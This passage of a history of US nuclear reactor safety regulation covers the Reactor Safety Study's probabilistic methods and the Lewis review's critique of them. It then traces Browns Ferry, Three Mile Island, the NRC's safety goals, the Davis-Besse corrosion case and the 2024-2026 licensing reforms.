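Together the two breaks melt the core 11 times in a million reactor-years, and the small break accounts for ten of those. Perfect protection against the large break would reduce the total by only 9%, while halving the failure rate of cooling after a small break would reduce it by 45%. The AEC had concentrated on the largest break, but an analyst who considers how often pipes break may conclude that it should have worried more about the small ones.

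The event tree needs a failure rate for each system, and the team calculated those rates with fault trees. The analyst starts with a failure, such as "no water reaches the core", and works backward through its possible causes, down to individual pumps, valves and human mistakes. If several things must all go wrong to cause the failure, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the analyst uses an "or" gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

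Take again two emergency pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, and so both fail once in 10,000 if the failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The shared cause happens once in 1,000 demands, and each pump fails on its own nine times in 1,000, so:

P(both fail) = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

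The pair now fails about once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often. If the pumps are the only part of the cooling system that can fail, a small break melts the core once in a million reactor-years instead of once in 10 million.

Rasmussen's team considered such common-cause failures the most uncertain part of its work. Earlier estimates of how often engineered systems fail had generally been lower than the rates seen in practice. The team looked for dependencies in its diagrams and in the plants' engineering, and reported that its results closely matched failure records where they existed.

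The team next collected component failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries, and added estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. Because the figures were uncertain, it gave each one a range. In most cases it assumed that the possible values followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that a figure could be, say, ten times too high or ten times too low.

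These ranges combine in the same way as the safety margins of the 1960s. If the frequency of small breaks is uncertain by a factor of 10, the failure rate of cooling is uncertain by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. With a central estimate of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt from a small break would then be between one in 1.3 million and one in 8,000.

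The team argued that this uncertainty was tolerable. Engineers comparing the reliability of two designs usually need answers within a factor of three, but an estimate of a very small risk can be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful. Such an estimate can help show whether reactors are roughly as dangerous as airplanes, but it is less useful for judging whether a plant meets a numerical target, such as the AEC staff's informal limit of one major accident in a million reactor-years.

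In the last steps, the team estimated how much radioactive material would escape on each path that melted the core. This depended mainly on how the containment failed and whether the sprays and filters worked. The team sorted the releases into categories by size and added up the frequencies in each. It then combined the releases with weather records from reactor sites and census figures for the people living nearby, and assumed that some of them would evacuate. A computer calculated the deaths, illnesses and property damage for each of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

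### What the team found

The team studied two plants, each the largest of its type that was about to start running. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia has a 788-megawatt (electrical) pressurized-water reactor. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania has a 1,065-megawatt boiling-water reactor, in which the cooling water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel.

For such plants, the team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The draft of August 1974 gave a figure of one in 17,000, which Wellock calls an "overall accident probability". The two figures almost certainly measure the same thing, because the team held that only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactive material. At the final rate, 100 reactors, the number the country expected to have by about 1980, would have a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year, or nearly one in five over 40 years.

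Wellock writes that the draft's high figure ended the hold that one in a million had on regulators. The figure is closer to Rasmussen's rough 1973 estimate than it looks, because that estimate covered only core melts with serious health effects. The final report puts the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, which is lower than his estimate. The surprise was how often the team expected fuel to melt and how rarely it expected a melted core to cause early deaths.

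| Early deaths in one accident | Chance per reactor per year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300 (the largest the team calculated) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The team agreed with the AEC's advisers that a containment building would eventually fail if the core melted. But it expected that in most cases the molten fuel would take some time to melt through the concrete floor, and that the soil below would trap nearly all the radioactive material except the gases. Meanwhile, much of the airborne material would settle on surfaces inside the building, or the sprays would wash it out. High pressure or flying debris might also break the containment open. The team considered these failures less likely, but they could release much more material.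 It estimated that the most likely core melt would cause less than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

According to Wellock, small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the risk. The accidents that the AEC assumed in licensing contributed less, as did a burst reactor vessel. The Safeguards Committee had worried about burst vessels since 1965, but the team concluded that they were too unlikely to affect the total risk.

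This result was more useful to engineers than the one-in-20,000 estimate. For example, the team found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, contributed heavily to the risk of a core melt in pressurized-water reactors. Within three years of the final report, the affected plants had dealt with the problem.

### One candle at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, between the study's draft and final reports, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those that powered and controlled Unit 1's emergency cooling systems. The operators lost all of these systems. They opened relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure, then used pumps outside the emergency systems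 to keep the core covered with water, and the fuel did not melt.

The plant had several emergency pumps, so losing one would not have left the core without cooling. But the cables for backup systems ran so close together that one fire could reach them. Shared causes account for a tenth of failures in the two-pump calculation above, but at Browns Ferry the fire stopped every emergency pump for Unit 1. An analyst who multiplied the pumps' separate failure rates would have called this practically impossible.

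Rasmussen's team tried to calculate how close the fire had come to melting the core. Among other things, it had to estimate how long the relief valves would keep working and how long repairs would take. It assumed both times followed exponential curves and based the valve curve on a single observed failure time. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the exponential assumption extremely dubious for repairs. On an exponential curve, a repair is most likely to be finished at the moment the equipment breaks, but every repair takes some minimum time.

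Event trees and fault trees also handle fires badly, because their branches allow only success or failure. A fire can be small or large, and a crew may put it out early or late. Lewis and colleagues did not accept the team's conclusion that fires added negligibly to the total risk. But they thought the team had overstated the risk by underestimating people's ability to adapt during an accident, which the operators at Browns Ferry had shown.

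### A summary that calmed too much

The NRC published the final report on October 30, 1975, with an executive summary that grew out of the section Ramey had wanted. The summary compared 100 nuclear plants with other dangers and concluded that the other dangers were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. It estimated the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many by hitting an American population center. It put the chance of someone living near a reactor dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year. The NRC's press release repeated several of these comparisons, and the agency's chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

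Some of the figures for other dangers came from counting past events, such as airplane crashes that killed 100 or more people, which happened about every two years. No accident at an American commercial nuclear plant had ever caused a significant release, so the team had to calculate every figure for reactors. The graphs gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and four for the deaths, but the text presented the comparisons with much more confidence than such a new method justified.

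The comparisons also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that it had no figures on long-term harm from other kinds of accident. But in nuclear accidents, most of the harm can be long-term. The summary's table lists 170 extra cancers a year after an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. If that rate lasted 30 years, it would add up to about 5,000 cancers, from an accident that the summary implies would kill fewer than ten people early. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, by a Canadian group opposed to nuclear power, lists the study's worst case as 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. The summary gives the number of early deaths but not the total number of cancers.

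The team was right that cancers from an accident, spread over decades, would be hard to detect among the 17,000 a year that it expected in the exposed population of 10 million without an accident. But the accident would still have caused the resulting deaths, and a reader of the graphs would not have known that the comparison left them out.

The team had also left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it. It disclosed this omission and acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident. It declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, which it thought a broader part of society should decide. Few people who quoted the summary's comparisons mentioned these cautions.

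### The Lewis review

After the report came out, critics objected to its substance and to how the team had treated comments on the draft. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear matters, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It deliberately chose both past critics and past defenders of the study. The reviewers included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist; Herbert Kouts, who had once chaired the Safeguards Committee; and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization.

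The Risk Assessment Review Group reported in September 1978 that the study's method was sound. It rejected the objection that fault trees and event trees were fundamentally flawed, because the trees only apply logic. The results depended on the quality of the data and on how well the diagrams represented the plant, and the group found a great deal wrong with both.

Their harshest criticism concerned a formula for common-cause failures. The team wanted the chance that three neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 10¹² attempts, and the team took this as its low estimate. For its high estimate, it assumed that the other rods also fail in 1% of the cases when one does, which gives once in a million. It then took the geometric mean:

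P = √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the two estimates is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the geometric mean. Nothing justified choosing the geometric mean, and the low estimate left out the shared cause of failure that the team was trying to measure. The formula also gives absurd results for more rods. For five rods, the low estimate falls to 10⁻²⁰ and the answer to 10⁻¹³, although the shared cause is as likely as before. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

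The error did less damage to the study than this suggests. The reviewers estimated that shutdown would fail about six times in 100,000 demands, based on 659 reactor-years of experience and a failed shutdown system found during a test at a German reactor. That was four to five times the team's estimate, a much smaller gap than the one between the team's calculation and an ordinary average.

They also objected that the team had applied its results from two plants to a hundred without allowing for differences between plants. Peach Bottom had a device that automatically stopped some of its pumps, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other boiling-water reactors lacked the device in 1975.

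Other errors made the risk look larger. When the team sorted releases by size, it added 10% of each category's probability to the categories on either side. The reviewers called this "plain wrong" and noted that it raised the estimate. The team had also adopted many of the pessimistic assumptions that regulators used in licensing. Since the reviewers couldn't tell whether these errors outweighed the optimistic ones, they declined to say whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low.

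Lewis's group was certain only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five, and gave no figure of its own. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. He thought Rasmussen agreed.

Von Hippel went further than the others, doubting that the method could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. In 1978 the country's largest commercial reactors had about 300 reactor-years of experience without a core melt. Under the 3/N rule, that record ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 100 per reactor-year. The claim that the true rate was 200 times lower depended entirely on the calculation.

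The utilities' research organization agreed with Lewis's group on most points in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, but it maintained that the study had probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by more than a factor of four. On that view, the chance of a core melt was at most one in 5,000 per reactor-year. The utilities had a commercial interest in the answer. Setting that limit also requires knowing how much the study had missed, which Lewis's group thought nobody could say.

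The reviewers found the report nearly impossible to follow, which they thought had made proper peer review very difficult. People had sent about 90 letters about the draft, containing more than 1,800 pages of comments. Lewis and colleagues found that the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. They had some sympathy, because serious comments were buried among others from people with no evidence or expertise, but they thought part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality". They also thought the staff should have stopped defending the control-rod calculation long before.

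They also criticized the NRC for making too little use of the study's best results. Rasmussen's team had shown that small leaks, human error and transients contributed a great deal to the risk, but neither the agency's research program nor its regulators had changed their priorities to match.

### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC's commissioners accepted these findings on January 18, 1979. In a statement that day, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have the study, and to enclose it with any copies they sent out later.

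The commissioners still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in their decisions, wherever the data were good enough. The staff could use it to rank possible accidents by importance, compare designs and set priorities for research and inspection. But they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, or use its model of health effects to decide whether to license a particular site.

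The distinction makes sense because some errors cancel in a comparison. In the pipe-break example, suppose emergency cooling fails once in 10 demands, not once in 100 as the analyst assumed. The chance of a core melt is then ten times higher than calculated, but the small break is still ten times more important than the large one. An engineer using the calculation to decide which break to work on first would make the right choice, but a regulator using it to decide whether the plant was safe enough might make a serious mistake.

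Comparisons can still go wrong when an error affects only one side. If the analyst misses a common cause that disables cooling after a large break but not after a small one, the analysis could rank the two accidents in the wrong order. The instructions partly allowed for this, because they let the staff compare accidents only if they were similar enough that gaps in the data would not distort the result.

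The commissioners also told the staff to look for past decisions that had relied on the study's risk estimates and to examine the technical problems the reviewers had raised, including fires, common causes and human error. The staff had until June 30, 1979, to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island happened on March 28, about three months before that deadline.

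## 1979 to 2026: Three Mile Island, and rules that combine margins with calculated risk

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized-water reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. Hot water from the core passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purified the feedwater when the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped.

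Without feedwater to carry heat away, the water in the reactor grew hotter and its pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady. Eight seconds after the feedwater pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Reactors went through several such disturbances a year, and up to this point the plant had responded as its designers intended.

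### A valve stuck open

The relief valve should have closed after about 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen. Instead it stuck open, and water and steam poured out of the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only that the valve's control had lost its electric current, not whether the valve had moved. The plant was having a loss-of-coolant accident, though no pipe had broken.

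The backup feedwater pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes, because someone had left two valves closed after a test. More than 100 alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

After two minutes the emergency core cooling system started automatically and began to pump in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. A rising level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, and their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill up, because they would lose control of the pressure. So they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. But water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve.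 No instrument measured the water level in the core.

For more than an hour, the main coolant pumps kept a mixture of steam and water moving through the core, which cooled it well enough. Then the pumps began to shake, and the operators turned them off to protect them. The steam and water separated, and the top of the core dried out. At 6:22 a.m. a supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the reactor had lost about 32,000 gallons of water in two hours and 22 minutes, more than a third of its coolant. The loss averaged about 225 gallons a minute, so the emergency pumps could have replaced the water four times over if the operators had left them alone.

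They did not restore a strong flow for almost another hour. By then the cladding had been reacting with steam and giving off hydrogen, and the core was beyond saving. According to Walker and Wellock, about half of it melted. Some 20 tons of melted material flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel, which held. That afternoon hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, a little under half of what the building was designed to withstand.

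The public emergency lasted several more days. A bubble of hydrogen had collected in the vessel, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that it might become explosive. The governor had already advised pregnant women and young children to leave. About 144,000 people evacuated over five days, before the NRC established that the vessel held too little oxygen for the bubble to burn.

### What the margins protected and what they missed

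Of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped from the plant. Under the AEC's 1962 siting calculation, a melted core of this size would release about 200,000 curies even from an intact containment, 10,000 times as much. The calculation assumed that a quarter of the iodine would stay in the building's air, but most of the iodine at Three Mile Island stayed dissolved in water. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that researchers could attribute to the accident.

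The containment building therefore did what the AEC had wanted, in an accident its designers had not foreseen. They had sized it for the steam from the largest pipe break, which made it strong enough to withstand a hydrogen fire too. The AEC's cooling limits allowed no more than 1% of the hydrogen that the cladding could produce, but nearly half of the cladding reacted at Three Mile Island. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such containment building. Iodine-131 levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high after Chernobyl as after the plant's own accident.

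But the result does not prove that a containment will hold whatever happens to the fuel. Water reached the core again before the melted part could break through the vessel, so nobody learned whether the building would have survived a breach of the vessel. The building was also not fully sealed during the accident. Its isolation valves were set to close when the pressure inside rose, which took hours, and in the meantime radioactive water flowed through ordinary pipes into a neighboring building. Most of the radioactive gas that reached the public came from that neighboring building.

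The AEC and NRC had assumed that the most likely loss-of-coolant accident was a break in a large pipe, which automatic systems must handle within seconds. At Three Mile Island those systems did act, but the operators misread their instruments over the next two hours. The single-failure criterion covered one broken component but not a crew turning off working equipment, as happened there.

A similar failure had also occurred on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The fuel was unharmed because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his colleagues that the same mistake at full power could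 uncover the core. He wanted the company to send new instructions to all its customers, but they had not received any by March 1979. The NRC also knew about the event, but its staff had treated it as one plant's problem.

### Had the Reactor Safety Study predicted it?

Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) soon pointed out that Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, transients and human error above the large pipe break. The accident involved all three. But the team had studied Surry, a Westinghouse plant, and Peach Bottom, a General Electric one. Babcock & Wilcox's steam generators held much less water than Westinghouse's, so a loss of feedwater raised the reactor's pressure faster. The relief valve therefore opened much more often, and each time it could stick open. A risk assessment of a Babcock & Wilcox plant might have shown this, but nobody had published one.

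John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College, chaired the commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission noted that American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and concluded that, based on the Reactor Safety Study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one in that time.

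That is true of the leak but not of the melted core. The study put the frequency of the smallest class of pipe break at about one in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the open valve was a leak of similar size. In 400 reactor-years the chance of at least one such leak is:

1 − e^(−400/1,000) ≈ 33%

A small leak melts the core only if the cooling then fails. The study estimated the rate of core melts from any cause at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of a melt within 400 reactor-years was 2%. If the true rate had been one in 2,000, the chance would have been 18%. One accident cannot prove that the study's estimate was too low, but the accident is easier to explain if it was, at least for this type of plant.

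The team had also counted human error mainly as people failing to do something, such as open a valve. It hardly considered that trained operators might switch off the emergency cooling for reasons that seemed good to them. Still, the study had pointed regulators toward the right class of accident four years early, and Lewis's reviewers had complained in 1978 that the NRC was not looking at such accidents.

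### The Kemeny Commission and the NRC's response

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the fundamental problems were with people rather than equipment. The machinery was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. The commissioners described poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control panel, and companies and regulators who had failed to pass on what they knew, and they did not put most of the blame on the four men in the control room. Relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had stuck open nine times before the accident.

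The commission traced much of this to a conviction, shared by the industry and the NRC, that the plants were already safe enough. It also criticized reviewers for concentrating on the largest accidents and neglecting slower ones, which may depend on what people do. It found the NRC so deficient that it recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more authority.

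The NRC tightened operator training, testing and licensing, promoted the use of simulators, and had control rooms reassessed. It put at least two resident inspectors at each site. It paid for studies of small breaks and transients and for research on damaged fuel and hydrogen. It also set up an office to review reports from operating plants, so that another incident like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

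A new rule also required a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of every plant. This brought distance and population back into regulation after the sites had been chosen, and it gave nearby governments a way to obstruct a plant. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it commercially. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided to assume that officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand, and it then licensed Seabrook. In 1961 Justice Douglas had predicted that no agency would refuse to license a finished plant. The NRC had granted Shoreham a low-power license, and the state stopped the plant.

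The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses after the accident. It issued its first new full-power license in August 1980 and more than 40 others over the next nine years.

### A goal of one-tenth of one percent

The accident made it harder to argue that severe accidents were too unlikely to analyze, and harder to trust any particular estimate of their probability. The NRC was cautious about using PRA. Its tabulation of PRA results in the 1980s indicated that the real risk of a core melt could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. In 1985 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed that the NRC should use PRA only as a supplement.

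But the NRC did decide, in a policy statement of August 1986, how much risk it was aiming for. Its qualitative goals were that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives went with them, each set at 0.1% of a risk that people already face:

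| | Early death from a reactor accident | Cancer death from reactor operation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risk | Average person within about one mile | Average person within ten miles |
| Comparable risk from other causes, per year | 1 in 2,000 (all accidents) | 1 in 500 (all cancers) |
| Limit at 0.1%, per year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The goals were an official answer to Chauncey Starr's question, "How safe is safe enough?" They were not licensing requirements, and a plant that met them still had to satisfy every rule.

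Engineers cannot measure a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident, so the NRC's staff worked backward to quantities closer to the machinery. Let F be the frequency of a large release that happens before people can evacuate, and p the chance that such a release kills an average person living within a mile. The first objective then requires:

F × p ≤ 1 in 2 million per year

If we take p to be 3% for illustration, F must be no more than about one in 60,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's staff came to use benchmarks of one in 100,000 for large early releases and one in 10,000 for core damage. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the core-damage benchmark allows an average of one damaged core per century.

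The goals limit the average risk to individuals near a plant, so a plant could meet both objectives and still pose the danger of an accident that kills few people but ruins a large area. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Three cores melted. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people left their homes.

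### Studying the plants one at a time

In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a PRA. NUREG-1150, an NRC study that Walker and Wellock date to 1991, analyzed five plants. The estimated frequency of core damage from failures that began inside the plant's own systems ranged from about one in 250,000 per reactor-year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to one in 3,000 at Zion, which the AEC had once used as a benchmark for sites in heavily populated areas.

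The weak point at Zion was a support system, a single supply of cooling water for both the emergency pumps and the seals of the main coolant pumps. Losing it could cause a leak and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Both sets of pumps met the single-failure criterion on paper, and neither analyzing an assumed pipe break nor comparing averages across the fleet would have revealed the problem. Changes to the plant and its procedures cut the estimate to about one in 16,000.

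Two of the five plants were Surry and Peach Bottom, which Rasmussen's team had studied. The new estimate for Surry was close to the old one. At Peach Bottom, the new study estimated that fire was about four times as likely to damage the core as all failures inside the plant's systems combined, though the earlier team had considered fire negligible. The earthquake estimates still depended heavily on judgment. Two groups of experts disagreed about how often strong earthquakes occur in the eastern United States, and their answers gave core damage frequencies for Peach Bottom that differed by a factor of about 25.

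By the 1990s the industry wanted PRA for a different reason. In a 1994 report for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, the consulting firm Towers Perrin complained that the NRC hardly distinguished important requirements from trivial ones and was pricing nuclear power out of the market. In 1995 the commissioners unanimously adopted a policy that encouraged the use of PRA throughout regulation, partly to remove "unnecessary burdens on licensees". PRA was to complement defense in depth, not replace it. Two years later the commissioners required a containment spray in a new Westinghouse design, although risk calculations indicated that the plant was safe enough without one.

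In 1998 the NRC issued guidance that turned the policy into a procedure for judging changes to a plant. The staff could normally accept a change that raised the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, and could consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total risk was low enough. A small increase in risk was not supposed to be sufficient by itself. The plant also had to keep its layers of defense and its safety margins, comply with existing rules, and monitor the effects of the change.

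### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a tube, the pressure could shoot the tube out and leave a hole. That August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their lids by December 31.

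Davis-Besse was among them. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring of 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but after talks with the company it agreed to February 16. A risk calculation supported the decision. The staff estimated that the possible cracks raised the frequency of core damage by about 5.4 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Over the 47 days of delay, that comes to:

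0.000054 × 47/365 ≈ 0.000007, or one chance in 140,000

When workers inspected the lid after the shutdown, they found cracks and a cavity. Boric acid, which is dissolved in the cooling water to help control the reactor, had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless-steel lining was left. It was at most about three-eighths of an inch thick and had bulged under a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Its designers had meant it to prevent corrosion, not to hold pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have burst within another 2 to 13 months.

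In 2004 the NRC calculated the danger again:

| | Estimate in late 2001 | Estimate in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Cracked tubes | Cracked tubes, the cavity, and faults in the emergency cooling |
| Chance of core damage over a year | 1 in 18,500 | 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170 |

The second figure is about 110 times the first. The two cover different faults, and the comparison shows what the first calculation missed. That calculation was about tubes breaking off and did not include a hole eaten through the lid itself. If the second estimate is spread evenly over the year, the chance of core damage during the delay was about one in 1,300. The actual chance would have been higher, because the cavity was deepest at the end.

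A better risk calculation would not have helped much, because the evidence was in the plant. Rust-colored deposits had formed on the lid, and air filters clogged so often that workers changed them every other day or so. FirstEnergy had not cleaned the lid properly and had given the NRC misleading accounts of its earlier inspections. It later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over those accounts. The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company expense. Even the first estimate of the added risk was more than five times the increase that the 1998 guidance would normally let the staff consider.

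Asking for a calculation was still reasonable, since closing a plant early is costly and most delays are harmless. But the calculation produced a definite number when the staff could have answered the question by inspecting the plant. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling. Engineers had sized that system for a larger break, but debris might have blocked its water supply.

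### Rewriting the rules, 2024 to 2026

The procedures that followed from the 1995 policy remain the basis of American reactor regulation, but since 2024 Congress and the White House have pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The law also cut fees for companies developing new types of reactor. It did not give the NRC the AEC's former job of promoting nuclear power.

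President Donald Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), and required a complete revision of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the schedule for that revision as nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them.

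The NRC was already developing Part 53, a separate set of rules for new types of reactor. It finished them more than a year ahead of the deadline in a 2019 law, Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The older rules assume large reactors cooled by water, whereas Part 53 applies to any type and lets designers make more use of risk analysis. It is optional, and it took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026).

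The proposals closest to the AEC's old method came on July 1, 2026, in a document of more than 550 pages, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Public comments closed on August 31. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported that the agency was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The main changes would be:

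- **Design-basis events.** Guidance would sort accidents by how often their first event happens. Frequent ones would stay in the design basis, with pessimistic assumptions and high-grade safety equipment. Applicants could analyze rarer ones less strictly, and could drop some that they judged not credible.
- **Siting.** The NRC would keep its preference for thinly populated areas but could allow a reactor in a denser one if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Reactors that met certain criteria would face simpler siting rules.
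- **Changes to existing plants.** Owners could use calculated changes in the frequency of core damage and large early releases to show that a modification does not need the NRC's approval in advance. They would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins.
- **Construction.** Companies could start building some parts of a plant once the NRC had accepted their application for review, before it granted a permit. The NRC would also face higher thresholds for demanding design changes during construction.

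The NRC wrote that risk assessment "would not replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis". Applicants would still have to assume a large release of radioactive material into the containment building, much as they have since 1962.

Other changes were final by late November. In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from demonstration reactors authorized by the Department of Energy or the military. A rule published on November 3 sets strict completion dates for contested hearings. The agency dropped a proposal to restrict which non-lawyers could represent the public (National Law Review, *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure*, 2026). The new procedures apply to cases announced from December 3.

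### The arguments over the new rules

In Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency estimates the proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. It also argues that risk models and computer simulations have improved greatly since it licensed most existing plants.

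The case is strongest for very small reactors. Radiant Industries, for example, is developing a reactor that would produce one megawatt of electricity from perhaps three megawatts of heat. Under the 1962 siting calculation, with the same containment and assumptions, the low population zone would extend about 21 miles from a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat and a fifth of a mile from one producing three. Applying siting rules written for the larger reactor to the smaller one would add cost without adding much safety.

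The argument is weaker for the frequency thresholds. The NRC chose to sort accidents by their first event because ranking whole sequences would usually require a full risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater, which is common and so would stay in the design basis. The danger came from what followed, which the frequency of a first event does not predict. Engineers must still estimate the frequency of rare first events from models and expert opinion, and a new type of reactor has no operating record.

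Weighing benefits against risks at a crowded site raises a similar problem. At Ravenswood in 1962, the benefits to the city were fairly easy to count, but the risk was not. The NRC has not yet written the guidance on how applicants should compare the two.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists had already objected to an early draft of Part 53. He told the NRC that it should require new reactors to be safer than existing ones, Utility Dive reported. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, criticized the same draft for its length. McGuire supported the July proposal in a comment for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, but urged the NRC to make sure that "guardrails remain".

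The October rule on reusing government data drew almost 140 comments. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, supporters called the usual route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian review, partly because some of the data might be classified. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's work of developing reactors, so this comes close to the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards had not changed.

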